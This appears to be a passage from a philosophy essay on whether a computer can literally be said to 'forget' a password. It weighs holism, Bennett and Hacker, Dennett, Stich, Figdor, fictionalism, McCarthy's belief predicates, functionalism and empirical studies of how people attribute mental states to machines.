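The usual reply is that animals and infants also lack much of what surrounds an adult's beliefs. *How Beliefs Are Like Colors*, a dissertation about what ordinary people attribute to believers, gives the example of a cat called Anouk, who believes that it is dinner time but presumably has no beliefs about clocks. McCarthy similarly says that his dog can want to go out without knowing that it is a dog, or even that it wants to go out. Davidson denied that creatures without language have beliefs. Anyone who disagrees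 with him has to accept that a believer needs fairly few related beliefs.

It is hard to say how few beliefs a believer can have. McCarthy allows as few as three. He says a thermostat may believe that the room is too hot, too cold or all right, and that it has no other beliefs. He is still a kind of holist, because he thinks we can't define mental concepts one at a time and must fit the whole system of them to what we observe, as physicists do with "electron" and "quark". He also grants that nobody would bother with the concept of belief if there were only thermostats to think about, much as nobody would bother with the concept of number if there were only zero and one. This makes his position consistent, but it doesn't answer a holist like Davidson, whose claim is about the believer, not our concepts. Three states unconnected to anything else might be no more like beliefs than three parroted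 sentences are.

The comparison with animals is weaker support for attributing a mental state to the laptop than it first appears. Anouk's belief about dinner takes her to the kitchen, makes her yowl at whoever usually feeds her, and changes when she finds her bowl already full. The browser's record has very few such connections. It fills in a box, and the browser offers to update it if Ruth types a different password. So the argument is strong against an ordinary password database because the database does so little, and it would be weaker against a machine that did more.

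It also has two limits. First, it matters only if forgetting requires having once believed something, and the examples of the painter's farmyard and Dotto's distrusted names leave that open. Second, even if it succeeds, it gives no reason to think that Ruth's sentence is short for anything. She might mean "forgot" in the full sense and be wrong about her laptop.

### Verbs for living creatures

Max Bennett, a neuroscientist, and Peter Hacker, a philosopher, think that talk of computers remembering is senseless rather than false. In their view, we have to settle whether an attribution makes sense before we can ask whether it is true. It makes no sense to attribute thought to an oyster, for example, because nothing an oyster could do would count as behaving thoughtfully. Following Ludwig Wittgenstein, they hold that we can say something sees or hears only if it is a human being or behaves like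 one. We learn psychological verbs by learning what behaviour warrants them, so the link to behaviour is part of their meaning. Bennett and Hacker are not behaviourists, since they accept that someone can be in pain without showing it, but they think a thing must be capable of showing a mental state before we can sensibly attribute one to it.

Bennett and Hacker mainly criticize neuroscientists who write that the brain knows or decides things. They call this the mereological fallacy, which is attributing to a part what makes sense only of the whole animal. In *Reply to Professor Dennett and Professor Searle* (2006), they consider it a mistake to attribute psychological properties to computers too, but not a mereological one. Saying that computers remember is, they write, "merely a façon de parler", a manner of speaking, because we store information in a computer as we do in a filing cabinet,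 and filing cabinets can't remember anything. Computers don't literally calculate either, any more than slide rules did, because literal calculation requires a grasp of concepts and rules.

The filing cabinet isn't a very close match for Ruth's browser, because she has to open the drawer and find the folder herself, whereas the browser matches the address and fills in the box. Bennett and Hacker also describe knowledge as an ability, and say that an animal that knows something can act and respond in ways it otherwise could not. The browser can likewise do something with the record that it can't do without it. They would presumably answer that we use the browser to fill in the box, as we used slide rules to get results, and that filling it in isn't the browser's behaviour. That may be correct, but it is a substantive view about what behaviour is, and a competent speaker of English could reject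 it.

Daniel Dennett replied to their criticism of neuroscience in *Philosophy as Naive Anthropology* (2007), which is quoted at length in the Better Movement blog post *Does The Brain Think?*. He recalls that the computer scientists and neuroscientists he met talked about programs and parts of brains wanting and deciding things "without any nudges or raised eyebrows", and he says an average electrical engineer would explain household gadgets the same way. Dennett denies that this is a fallacy, because nobody attributes fully fledged belief to brain parts. They attribute a weaker sort of belief, without the usual connotations of responsibility and comprehension, and he has defended similar talk about thermostats and chess computers. Talking this way helps engineers divide a complicated system into simpler parts that each have some of a person's abilities, and keep dividing until they reach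 parts that need so little intelligence that a machine can replace them.

Dennett illustrates attenuated belief with a young child who can "sort of" believe that her Daddy is a doctor. Bennett and Hacker agree about the child. She says that Daddy is a doctor, and if someone asks where the doctor is, she points to his office, so she meets some of the normal criteria for the belief even if she fails others. But a part of the brain can't assert, answer or point. Bennett and Hacker also ask whether "sort of" believing something supplies a reason for acting, or only a sort of reason for a sort of action.

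The question is easier to answer for browsers than for brains. If Ruth's browser "sort of remembers" her password, we can infer that it will fill in the box at the right address, that the password will appear in its list, and that neither will happen once the record is gone. We can't infer that it will feel embarrassed. Browser users draw the first three inferences but not the last without being taught to, so this weaker sense of "remembers" seems clear enough to reason with.

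Bennett and Hacker's appeal to the rules of language also faces wider objections. In *The Nonsense View*, a chapter of her book *Pieces of Mind*, Figdor argues that their criticism of neuroscience fails by their own standards, and notes that neuroscientists who know about it don't endorse it. *Do Brains Think?* treats their view as the opposite extreme from that of Quine, who thought it nonsense to divide the truth of a single statement into a linguistic component and a factual one. If Quine was right, rules of language alone couldn't rule out a computer that remembers, without facts about computers. But Dennett's evidence about usage doesn't settle the matter for the inflationist either, since he says that scientists are stretching ordinary usage. If a verb is stretched so far that it means something different for the browser than for Ruth, the engineers could be speaking correctly and a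 deflationist could still deny that the browser had forgotten anything in the sense that applies to Ruth.

### "Until proven innocent"

McDermott (1976), in *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, warned AI researchers against "wishful mnemonics", which the programming magazine Dr. Dobb's explains as names for what you would like a program to do, as opposed to what it does. In a passage quoted by the AI researcher Melanie Mitchell and reproduced in the blog post *Wishful mnemonics* (2023), he writes that a researcher who calls the main loop of his program "UNDERSTAND" is "(until proven innocent) merely begging the question", and is likely to mislead himself more than anyone. McDermott suggests calling the loop "G0034" instead and seeing whether the researcher can still convince anybody that it implements some part of understanding. According to Envisioning's *Wishful mnemonics*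 (2026), the phrase came back into use in 2025 and 2026 through Mitchell's writing about large reasoning models.

We can try the remedy on case A. Suppose a programmer has written a routine called "forget", which finds the record with a given address and removes it from the database. If we rename the routine G0034, we can ask, without being influenced by the name, whether removing the record amounts to forgetting the password. McDermott's phrase "until proven innocent" leaves open the possibility that it does.

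The name can also mislead Ruth about things she would want to know. If she sells her laptop because it has "forgotten" her password, she may not realise that traces of the record can remain on it. In case C, she may waste an evening searching her settings for a password that was never saved.

An inflationist can accept all of this, just as an inflationist can accept Alston's advice about curing confusions. McDermott's warning supports only caution about the word "forgot". Either holism or the principle about living creatures, if it were sound, would show that the laptop has not forgotten anything in the sense that Ruth has. But neither implies that "forgot" is shorthand for a report about a disk, so the shorthand reading depends on paraphrase, which works best in case A and for a speaker who already knows about the record. Even there, the paraphrase shows that the technician's sentence could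 replace Ruth's, but leaves open whether she meant the same thing by hers.

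## Do speakers mean it literally?

We could replace Ruth's complaint about her laptop with a technician's report, but we would still know little about what she means by "forgot". The verb has at least four possible readings. She may be using it in its ordinary sense, just as she would of her husband. Or "forget" may have an established second sense in computing, as "memory" has. Or she may be using a metaphor, as when she calls her husband a bear, in which case the word keeps its usual meaning and she relies on her hearers to work out her point. Or she may be mildly pretending, talking as if the laptop were a forgetful person, and her hearers can work out from this what has happened to the login page.

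These readings overlap. Metaphors often become second senses of a word, as happened with the computer "mouse". Metaphor and pretence also overlap on the account of the philosopher Kendall Walton, who explains many metaphors as games of make-believe. The ordinary sense is still distinct, because it is the only reading on which Ruth says that what happens to her when she forgets also happened to her laptop. If she means the sentence in one of the other ways, it doesn't support inflationism, though the laptop might still have mental states.

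### Puns and disclaimers

One traditional test for whether a word has two senses is to use it once to cover both. "The kitchen and the computer both have a mouse" is a pun, and so is "My grandfather and my laptop both died on Tuesday." "My laptop and I both forgot the password" may be funny, but it doesn't seem to be a pun. The same contrast appears with "so has" and "so did". "My laptop has forgotten the password, and so has my husband" sounds natural, but "My laptop died, and so did my grandfather" sounds wrong. On this evidence, "forgot" has not split into two meanings as "died" has.

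This evidence is weaker than it looks, because closely related senses often pass the test. "Lunch was delicious but took two hours" uses "lunch" first for some food and then for an event, and hardly anybody notices. A computing sense of "forget", perhaps "lose stored information", could be close enough to the ordinary sense to pass in the same way. A sentence can also be funny without using a word in two senses. "The bishop and the cat both had sardines for lunch" is funny because it pairs a bishop with a cat, though "had sardines" means the same for both. The test also can't detect pretence. A child who says "Teddy and I are both hungry" is pretending that Teddy is hungry, not making a pun.

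Another test is whether a speaker can use the word and then deny that it really applies. "My laptop has forgotten the password, but of course it doesn't really forget things" sounds fine. "My husband has forgotten the password, but of course he doesn't really forget things" needs an explanation, perhaps that he is hiding the password from the children. This suggests that Ruth was not using "forget" in its ordinary sense when she spoke about the laptop.

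But a speaker who adds "not really" need not have been using the word in a special sense. People who say that France is a hexagon, but not really, are using "hexagon" loosely, not in a technical geographical sense. A disclaimer may also come from a theory that the speaker holds. A student who has just read Descartes may say that the dog wants its dinner, but that dogs don't really want anything. The student is expressing a new view about dogs, which doesn't establish that "wants" had a different meaning in the first half of the sentence. Similarly, Ruth may mean "forgot" in the ordinary way and then, on reflection, decide that what she said was false.

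If we ignore these complications for a moment, the readings make different predictions about the two sentences.

| Reading of "forgot" | "My laptop and I both forgot the password" | "…but of course it doesn't really forget" |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sense | No pun | Contradiction |
| Established second sense | Pun, unless the senses are close | Acceptable |
| Metaphor | Usually a pun | Acceptable |
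| Pretence | No pun | Acceptable |

Most people would probably hear no pun in the first sentence and would accept the disclaimer. These judgements seem to fit pretence best, but hardly anyone who complains about a laptop would say they were pretending. The second-sense reading remains possible if the two senses are close, and so does the ordinary reading if something other than a change of meaning can explain why the disclaimer is acceptable.

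Ruth's willingness to accept correction doesn't show whether she means "forgot" literally. In case C, where the browser never saved a password, her son can tell her so, and she will probably reply, "Oh, then it hasn't forgotten it." So she was making a claim that facts about the laptop could refute, not just venting, but people can also make such claims through metaphor or pretence.

### One meaning with a movable standard

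*A Content Theory of Belief* (Stich, 1983) maintains that the verb "believes" has a single meaning. Stich was arguing against philosophers who distinguish a sense that reports how the believer thinks of something from a sense that relates the believer directly to the thing. In the second sense, a person could have a belief about Jones without thinking of him as Jones. Rejecting this distinction doesn't show that "believes" means the same for people and machines, but Stich's account of the single meaning offers the explanation that the ordinary reading needs.

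According to Stich, when we say that Andrea believes that lead floats on mercury, we act out saying "lead floats on mercury" without asserting it, and claim that Andrea is in a state similar to the one that would normally lead us to say it sincerely. Two states can be similar in their causes and effects, in the other beliefs that surround them, or in what they refer to, and which similarity matters depends on the conversation. For example, in 1983 the Soviet Union was more like Canada in a discussion of climate, but more like Cuba in a discussion of politics.

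Stich imagines two quiz show producers who want to stop a child called Alice from winning the grand prize. One suggests asking her what *E* equals in Einstein's equation. The other objects that she knows that *E* = *mc*². This sounds true because the producers only care about what Alice would answer. If she had to use the equation to solve a physics problem, we would deny that she knew it. Likewise, we say that a dog barking at the foot of an oak believes that the squirrel is up there, until a sceptic asks whether the dog knows that squirrels are animals. Stich concludes that the same sentence about the dog can be true in one conversation and false in another.

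If "forgot" works like this, Ruth could have been right both that the laptop forgot the password and that it doesn't really forget, without changing the meaning of her verb. At the login page, all that matters is that the laptop used to supply the password and now doesn't, and in that respect it is quite like a person who has forgotten. When she adds that it doesn't really forget, she invites a fuller comparison with people, and the laptop is not similar enough. Stich thinks philosophers deliberately shift the comparison in the same way. John Haugeland had argued that programs which answer questions about a story don't understand it, because they have no concern for who they are. Stich says Haugeland makes this conclusion tempting by concentrating on situations that involve embarrassment, guilt or self-image, where computers differ most from people.

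Still, the account supports the inflationist less than it seems to. Stich holds that to attribute any belief is to presuppose a whole psychology, in which beliefs interact with desires, perception and inference, and he thinks a dog has one. A password database has no such psychology, and the standards of ordinary conversation never seem loose enough to make up for that. So if Ruth is using a concept like Stich's, she may well be speaking literally and saying something false. Stich could accept this result, since he leaves open whether the words of everyday psychology are true of anybody.

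### The argument from shared models

Figdor reaches a literal reading of biologists' talk partly by ruling out the nonsense, metaphorical and technical readings. Her positive argument starts from scientists' mathematical models. Psychologists often model a person's choice as a build-up of evidence to a threshold, at which point the person chooses. The same model fits the behaviour of fruit flies. Figdor's reasoning, according to another review of *Pieces of Mind*, is that if one model works for both people and flies, it is simpler to suppose that its parts stand for the same things in each, so the psychological verb applies to both.

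Figdor compares this with the periodic table's effect on words like "gold". Once chemists had an objective way to sort substances, everyday impressions no longer determined what counted as gold. She thinks the same is now happening to psychological verbs, and that human decisions will turn out to be a special case of deciding rather than the standard for it. In *3. Literalism (Expanded Somewhat)* she points out that we already view human perception this way.

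She objects that the metaphorical reading begs the question. Someone who says that a fly "decides" only metaphorically must already have a meaning for "decide" that excludes flies, and has to say where that meaning came from. *4. The Technical View, and Summing Up* makes a similar objection to the technical reading, which she regards as the strongest competitor to her own view. One version holds that the verb refers to mere behaviour in flies and to something more in people. Another holds that in flies it refers to a weaker version of the human capacity. She wants a principled reason for drawing the line in either place. Mantis shrimp vision is very different from ours, but nobody calls it a diluted form of human sight.

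The reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews thinks Figdor has missed the possibility that what researchers call "episodic-like memory" in scrub jays is a full cognitive capacity in its own right, similar to human episodic memory but neither the same thing nor a lesser version of it. Drayson (2020), in *Why I am not a literalist*, objects that even if Figdor were right about the science, it wouldn't follow that the meaning of psychological words is changing radically.

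Even if Figdor's positive argument works for flies, it does little to show that the laptop literally forgot. That would take a successful model that covers forgetting in both people and browsers. People usually lose a password gradually, and a good reminder can bring it back. A browser's record stays perfect until someone deletes it or loses the key, so a model that fits Ruth's forgetting will not fit the browser's. Figdor's challenge to the metaphorical reading is more useful to an inflationist, because anyone who says that "forgot" is only a metaphor when applied to the laptop still has to explain why the word's usual meaning excludes machines, rather than assume that it does.

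### Speaking within a pretence

In his book *Mind as Metaphor*, the philosopher Adam Toon defends mental fictionalism, the view that talk of mental states is a useful pretence even when it is about people. In the shorter *Fictionalism and the folk*, he borrows the idea of make-believe from Walton. In one example, children play a game in which a doll is asleep when its eyes are closed. Anna looks at the doll and says, "She's sleeping now!" She is pretending, but she also tells the others something true, that the doll's eyes are closed. If they are open, she is mistaken.

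The children care about the imaginary baby. In other games we care about the real object, which Walton calls a prop, and the make-believe is just a handy way of describing it. His example is saying that the town of Crotone is on the arch of the Italian boot. The listener learns where Crotone is, though nobody thinks there is a boot in the Mediterranean. Toon thinks talk about beliefs and desires works like this. We pretend that people have certain states inside their heads in order to say something about how they behave.

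For memory, the pretence is that people carry a private notebook. In Toon's example from *Fictionalism and intentionality*, when we say that Tom believes the train to Exeter leaves at 12.03, we talk as if his notebook had an entry with that time. We are really asserting a collection of facts about Tom, for instance that he hurries to the platform at 12.02 and says "12.03" if someone asks. When we say he has forgotten, we are presumably pretending that the entry is missing or that he can't find it.

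Ruth's laptop really does contain something like a notebook. In case A it had an entry for her email, which her son deleted. Oddly, then, the picture that Toon considers a fiction about Ruth is close to a literal description of her browser. But Toon thinks the pretence is appropriate because of behaviour, not because of an inner entry, and he allows that it can be more or less appropriate. Treating a dog as if it had its address written down helps predict where it will go if it gets lost, though it can't tell anyone the address. The browser does less than the dog, so the pretence suits it less well.

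Toon's fictionalism therefore treats Ruth and her laptop as different in degree, and it explains why "My laptop and I both forgot the password" is not a pun. It explains the disclaimers less well. If both attributions are pretence, "but of course he doesn't really forget" should be nearly as acceptable for her husband as for the laptop, but it is much less acceptable. A narrower fictionalism, which treats only the attributions to machines as pretence, does better because it predicts this difference and can explain the joint sentence in the same way as the one about the child and the teddy.

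The narrower view also avoids an objection that Toon has to work hard to answer. Pretending seems to be a mental state, so a theory that treats mental states as fictions appears to undermine itself. Toon replies that sentences and other public signs can have content even if nothing inside the head does. A fictionalist only about laptops doesn't need this reply, because the person pretending is Ruth, who has a mind.

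Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, defends a narrower view of this kind, though it concerns the meaning of chatbots' output and not directly their mental states. He argues that the output is literally meaningless, and that users make believe that a character is speaking to them. His main example is the secretary of Weizenbaum, who created ELIZA. She had watched him write the program, yet after a few exchanges with it she asked him to leave the room. Weizenbaum took this as a sign of delusion. Mallory finds that hard to believe, because if she had really thought there was someone in the machine, she should also have thought that she was among the first people to meet a new form of life, and worried about switching it off at night. He thinks it more likely that she was absorbed in a kind of fiction and wanted privacy, as someone crying at a play might.

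The same reasoning works for Ruth. If she sincerely thought her laptop had a failing memory like her grandfather's, we would expect her to worry about it or at least try giving it a hint, such as mentioning tulips. Nobody gives a browser hints like this. Mallory also discusses reports such as "Siri says that the film is on at 8pm", which he considers literally false but informative, because hearers know how to extract the useful information from the make-believe. In the same way, hearers could learn from "The laptop forgot" that the login box is empty.

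Toon himself raises the obvious objection that people who attribute beliefs and desires don't feel they are pretending. Ruth would be baffled if asked what game she was playing. A fictionalist can answer that people often follow rules they have never put into words, and that make-believe can become routine. One of Walton's examples is the "male" and "female" connectors used by plumbers and electricians, who presumably don't think about the comparison when they order parts.

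That answer may cover too many cases. If an electrician imagines nothing when he asks for a male connector, it is simpler to say that "male" has a second sense, "having pins". An unnoticed pretence is hard to tell apart from an established meaning. One sign of an active pretence is that people readily extend it. Ruth is clearly pretending if she adds that the laptop is getting old and will remember when it's in a better mood, but almost certainly not if she picks "Forget This Network" from a menu. The pretence can be much richer with chatbots and robots. *Real Feeling and Fictional Time in Human-AI Interactions* (Krueger and Roberts, 2024) describes a make-believe that includes what artificial agents are doing when we aren't looking at them, which few people imagine about their browser.

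Mallory concedes that some users are not pretending. Someone who argues with a bot on social media without realising it is a bot would correctly deny that they were pretending. So pretence probably explains only some uses of "the computer forgot", and the same speaker may be pretending on some occasions and not on others.

### What people infer and predict

Introspection about sample sentences is limited evidence, and psychologists have studied what people assume about computers in other ways. In the 1990s Clifford Nass and his colleagues reported that people apply social rules to computers while agreeing that computers aren't human and have no feelings. In one experiment, people did more work for a computer that had earlier "helped" them. Nass explained this as mindlessness, in which a few social cues trigger a habit that people follow without considering whether it fits. More recently,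 researchers repeated some of the early experiments and found that people no longer treated desktop computers this way, perhaps because they had become so used to them.

If Nass is right, some of what people say to and about computers is habit, like saying "sorry" to a chair, rather than sincere attribution or pretence. Ruth might say that the laptop forgot simply because people say that when a familiar thing fails to give its usual answer.

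Levin, Saylor and colleagues, in *Thinking About Thinking in Computers, Robots, and People*, looked at what people infer when they are thinking about it. In their first experiment, 23 students read about invented properties of either a man called John or a Dell computer, and judged whether other things would have them too. Some of the properties concerned beliefs, desires or goals, such as a rule for predicting what someone will do from that person's preferences. Others concerned capacity and memory, such as a way of grouping stored information by when it arrived. (The researchers call only the first group "intentional", which is narrower than the philosophers' use of the word, since memories are about things too.)

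When the students had learned that John had a property, they extended 64% of the memory and capacity properties to a computer, but only 39% of the belief and goal properties. Memory is therefore among the things people most readily think computers share with us. This mildly supports the ordinary reading of "forgot" and suggests that "the laptop forgot" may be a safer attribution than "the laptop wants me to log in". However, the experiment didn't test the verb "forgot", and someone can think that a computer groups its data as John's brain does without thinking that it remembers anything.

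The difference disappeared in the other direction. Students who had learned about a computer's properties extended 42% of those involving beliefs and goals to a person, and 45% of the rest. The researchers suggest that people may have understood the belief and goal properties less mentally once they heard that a computer had them. If so, a mental description may lose some of its usual content when it is applied to a machine, as the second-sense reading would predict.

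The second experiment asked 33 people to predict behaviour. In one of its six scenarios, a person, a robot or a computer reaches for one of two objects, somebody swaps the objects, and participants predict whether the next reach will be for the same object or the same place. Choosing the object counts as treating the reacher as having a goal. Across the scenarios, 59% of predictions about the person were of this kind, compared with 38% for the computer and 45% for the robot. The robot's figure was not reliably different from either of the others.

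These figures need some caution because each group had only ten to twelve people. The scenarios also used more passive and mechanical wording for the computer than for the person and the robot, which may explain part of the gap. Even the person got only 59%, which suggests that the scenarios were a rather noisy measure of whether people see a goal. The study is also old (one scenario features a floppy disk), so it doesn't show how people now think about machines that talk.

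In *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025) asked 410 participants to rate how capable a language model was of consciousness and various other mental states. The participants then made decisions that they could revise after seeing a language model's advice. People who attributed more intelligence to the model, such as reasoning and planning, were much more likely to take the advice. The researchers found strong evidence against a positive link between attributing consciousness to the model and taking its advice. People who attributed more experience in general to it, including emotions, tended to take less advice.

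So people don't attribute all mental capacities together, and at least some of their attributions are connected with how they act. That counts against the idea that everyone who calls a machine intelligent is only pretending. But questionnaire ratings can also be loose or figurative, and someone who says that a model "reasons" may only mean that its answers tend to be good. Relying on the model's advice would make sense whether or not they meant the word literally.

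An experiment has to look beyond what people say to tell whether they mean it literally. Larghi and Datteri, in *Mentalistic stances towards AI systems*, point out that a man who shouts "You did not understand my request!" at a smart speaker may be speaking metaphorically. They also think he may picture the device in a way that is mental but doesn't involve beliefs, with one part turning his voice into text and another searching for the song. They suggest finding situations in which different pictures would lead people to behave differently. For passwords, researchers could watch what people do after they say that the browser forgot. Someone who thinks the record was lost might look for a backup, while someone who thinks the browser had a lapse might wait and try again.

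### From usage to truth

How English speakers use "forget" is evidence of what it means, because usage largely determines meaning. The ordinary reading becomes more likely if people accept the joint sentences, draw the same inferences about laptops as about each other, and treat disclaimers as corrections. If they draw fewer inferences when the subject is a machine, it becomes more likely that "forget" has a second sense.

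But a survey of speakers can't show that the laptop forgot in the same sense that Ruth forgets. Everyone in a village may sincerely say that a spring's water cures warts. Asking them will establish that they mean it, but we would still have to test the water to find out whether they are right. Likewise, if Ruth and every other speaker mean "forgot" in the ordinary sense, whether what they say is true depends on what the laptop is like and what forgetting requires.

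## Can the sentence be literally true of a computer?

John McCarthy denied that "The dog wants to go out" is shorthand, and he thought that attributing mental states to computers is sometimes correct if done conservatively. In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (McCarthy, 1979), he calls an attribution legitimate when it expresses the same information about a machine as it expresses about a person. He separately calls an attribution useful if it helps us understand the machine, predict what it will do, or repair it.

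We can't apply this rule to Ruth's laptop until we know how much information "forgot" expresses about a person. McCarthy's remarks on information suggest that when Ruth says her husband has forgotten the alarm code, we don't learn that he can be embarrassed about it. He says that a sentence gives us information by distinguishing the state something is in from other states it might have been in. Ruth's sentence distinguishes her husband's state today from his state last week, and from that of a visitor who never knew the code. Nobody was wondering whether he could feel embarrassment, so the sentence doesn't give us information about that.

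"My laptop has forgotten my password" does well on this test. It distinguishes case A, where Ruth's son deleted the record, from last week, when the laptop filled in the password automatically, and from case C, where the laptop never stored a password. But "My kettle is sulking" also distinguishes a broken kettle from a working one, and few people would call it literally true. The sentence has to give the same information about a machine as it would about a person, and McCarthy needs some account of what mental words mean to make sense of that requirement.

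### Two ways of defining a mental state

McCarthy first proposes defining mental words relative to an approximate theory, one that leaves out most of the detail of the world. His main example is deliberate action. He suggests that a machine's output is deliberate if it would have been different had the machine's intentions been different. To apply this test, we have to change the intentions and keep everything else the same, which makes sense only in a theory where intentions are a separate quantity. McCarthy compares two ski instructors who disagree about whether a pupil would have stayed upright if he had bent his knees. When they watch the film, they agree that he would have, because they share a theory of skiing in which knees and weight are separate factors, so neither has to imagine a whole alternative world.

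The same method works for passwords. Let *r* be 1 if the browser has a record of Ruth's password and 0 if it doesn't, let *k* be 1 if it has the key, and let *m* be 1 if it can find the password box on the page. Let *u* be 1 if the browser fills in the box. Then

*u* = *r* × *k* × *m*.

In case A, *r* is 0 and the other two are 1, so the theory implies that the box would have been filled in if the browser had still had the record. To test this, we change *r* and leave *k* alone, so it doesn't matter whether Ruth's son would have deleted the key instead if the record had survived. We can say that the browser has the password when *r* × *k* is 1, and has forgotten it when *r* × *k* used to be 1 and is now 0. On this definition, the browser has forgotten the password in cases A and B, but not when a redesigned page makes *m* 0.

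McCarthy warns that a concept like this may seem to vanish if we examine it too closely. Someone who studied the magnetic or electrical state of every part of the disk would find nothing labelled "forgotten", just as someone who studied the skier's molecules would not find a failure to bend the knees. He also distinguishes questions inside an approximate theory, which usually have definite answers, from the question of whether to accept the theory. This distinction also helps the deflationist, who can agree that the browser has forgotten the password according to the little theory above but deny that the theory has anything to do with minds. To answer that, an inflationist needs a way to tell when a theory of a machine is a theory of its mental states.

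McCarthy's second proposal, which he calls a second-order structural definition, is meant to provide one. He begins with a predicate *B*(*s*, *p*), which means that a machine in state *s* believes the sentence *p*. An engineer who knows how a particular machine works can write such a predicate for it. But McCarthy thinks nobody can write a single one that covers every machine, so he goes up a level and looks for criteria for judging whether a proposed *B* is a good one. We prefer a *B* on which the machine's beliefs

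- are reasonably consistent and include some of their obvious consequences;
- change in sensible ways, for instance through observation or because someone has told the machine something;
- lead it to do what it believes will achieve its goals; and
- are as few as we need to account for its behaviour.

The last criterion ensures that stones have no beliefs, since they do nothing that a belief would help to explain. If more than one *B* meets the criteria, McCarthy counts the machine as believing something only if every reasonably good one ascribes that belief to it. He compares this to solving a cryptogram, where we never prove that our solution is the only possible one, but almost never find a second unless the message is very short.

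For Ruth's browser, we might try a *B* that attributes one belief for each readable record, such as "The password for Ruth's email is tulip47". These beliefs come from what Ruth types and stay the same until she types something else. If we give the browser the goal of filling in login boxes correctly, the beliefs also lead it to act sensibly. The browser draws almost none of their obvious consequences, which counts against this *B*. Adding the belief "Ruth is in a hurry" would explain nothing more, so economy rules it out. On the whole, the *B* without that addition looks acceptable, and under it the browser had a belief before the deletion and lacks it afterwards.

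McCarthy calls a belief predicate *B* "good" when the beliefs it attributes to a machine agree with our ideas of what the machine would believe, so someone who is sure that browsers believe nothing will think the best *B* for a browser is one that attributes no beliefs. Of his criteria, only economy bears on whether a browser has beliefs. The others concern what its beliefs would have to be like if it had any. A programmer who can explain everything the browser does in terms of records and keys may feel no need for beliefs at all. McCarthy replies that even someone with a complete listing of a program usually can't observe its state at a given moment, and that attributing beliefs may be the easiest way to express what they do know about it.

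### The teller and the climate controller

In *The Little Thoughts of Thinking Machines*, McCarthy imagines a customer saying of a cash machine, "It knows who I am because I gave it my secret number." A secret number is a password, so this is close to case D, where the email company's server keeps only enough to check what Ruth types. We would still say the machine knows the customer if it checked the number the way that server does, without being able to tell anyone what the number is.

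But *The Little Thoughts of Thinking Machines* is less firmly inflationary than this suggests. McCarthy also says that we needn't attribute to the teller the thought that there is no money in the account. Its designers built it to act as if it had that thought, and a customer who wants cash should treat it as if it knew such things. A deflationist could accept all of this. A few pages later, McCarthy drops the "as if" and says that the teller has beliefs such as "There's enough money in the account". He may have thought the difference too small to matter to someone who wants cash, but it matters a great deal to whether Ruth's sentence is literally true.

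The imagined climate controller is a better example for the inflationist, because "It has forgotten what climate I like" competes with other explanations that also ascribe mental states. The controller may be trying to do the right thing but failing because a valve is stuck. It may rank Grandpa above you and be keeping the room hot in case he comes in, or it may have mistaken you for him. Each explanation calls for a different remedy, and McCarthy says a child could suggest one by asking someone to tell the controller that Grandpa isn't here.

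Ruth's laptop allows fewer rival explanations. If her husband used it last and left his browser profile open, the password box will be empty because the browser is treating her as him. "It thinks I'm my husband" is then a better complaint than "It's forgotten my password", and switching profiles will fix the problem. So "forgot" rules out some alternatives, much as it does with people. Someone who greets Ruth by the wrong name may have forgotten hers or may have mistaken her for her sister.

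### The role of forgetting

McCarthy notes that his second-order definitions of psychological properties are much like ones the philosopher Hilary Putnam had already proposed. Putnam's proposal belongs to functionalism, the view that a mental state is whatever plays a certain functional role. Many ordinary things are defined by what they do. A doorstop, for example, is anything that holds a door open, so a brick can be one as truly as a rubber wedge can. If forgetting is like this, it doesn't matter that Ruth has neurons and her laptop has a disk.

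Functionalism also answers the common objection that a computer contains only electric currents and so has no room for a mind. Minsky, in *Why People Think Computers Can't*, suspects that computer experts believe this because they have become too used to explaining that there is nothing else inside the machine. A functionalist would say that the currents, like a brain's cells, are what the mental states are made of, so they don't take up space a mind would need. This reply doesn't establish functionalism, which Searle's Chinese Room argument aims to refute, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*.

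What would the role of forgetting be? For the kind that Ruth complains about, a reasonable first attempt is that something has forgotten a piece of information if and only if:

1. it acquired the information;
2. for some time afterwards, the information was available to guide what it did;
3. the information is no longer available to it; and
4. it still needs the information.

Case A seems to meet all four conditions. The browser acquired the password when Ruth typed it and agreed to save it, used it for months to fill in the box, and lost it when her son deleted the record. The fourth condition is less straightforward, because we would naturally say that Ruth needs the password and the browser doesn't need anything. A functionalist can explain the browser's need without mentioning Ruth's. Whenever she opens the login page, the browser still runs the search that used to find her password,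 so part of what it does still requires the missing information.

With "need" understood in this way, the definition excludes a notebook with a page torn out. The notebook once held the password, but the password never guided anything the notebook did, because notebooks don't do anything. The definition also excludes case C, because the laptop holds the password only while passing it on, so the password isn't available later. The server in case D has forgotten nothing, because the information it retained still guides its decisions about whom to let in, which is all the server uses it for. Some of these verdicts depend on how we describe the task. For example, if the server's job included telling customers their passwords, it would have forgotten all of them within moments.

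The definition also implies, oddly, that a phone that carries out "Forget This Network" usually hasn't forgotten anything. People usually choose that command when they are finished with a network, so the phone no longer needs the details it deletes and the fourth condition fails. This is some reason to think that "forget" has a separate sense on the menu. But the fourth condition may be too strict, since people can forget old locker combinations that they will never need again. If we drop it, both the phone and the browser in case A count as forgetting.

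Either way, it is fairly easy to show that the browser plays the role, but harder to show that this is the right role. The four conditions mention information and what it guides, but not belief, desire or inference, which many functionalists would include. They think mental states are defined in terms of one another, so what makes something a memory is partly how it combines with what the person wants and what else she believes. A definition that leaves this out may describe something that people and browsers have in common without describing forgetting.

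### Hauser's calculator

The philosopher Larry Hauser thinks we should be slower to conclude that a machine is doing something less than what we do. Hauser and Rapaport (2005), in *Why Isn't My Pocket Calculator a Thinking Thing?*, print his argument with comments by the computer scientist William Rapaport and Hauser's reply, all first presented in 1991. Hauser calls his calculator Cal and argues as follows:

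1. Calculating is thinking.
2. Cal calculates.
3. Therefore Cal thinks.

Most people accept the premises but reject the conclusion. The obvious way to do this is to say that "calculates" means something less when applied to Cal, because Cal lacks some feature that real calculation requires. Hauser considers four candidates for that feature: consciousness, autonomy, intentionality and unity. His test for each is that we mustn't hold Cal to a standard of thinking that people would fail or couldn't be known to meet.

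He says consciousness fails this test. If we had to know that something had conscious experience before crediting it with calculating, each of us would have to doubt whether anyone else can add. Autonomy fails too, since we must either rely on an inner sense of freedom, which we can't observe in others, or have a theory of free will, which would be much more doubtful than the claim that people think. This argument is a little hasty. I can't observe my neighbour's consciousness, but unlike Cal, she is built like me and behaves like me. Someone who thinks calculation requires consciousness can therefore be fairly sure that the neighbour calculates and fairly doubtful that Cal does.

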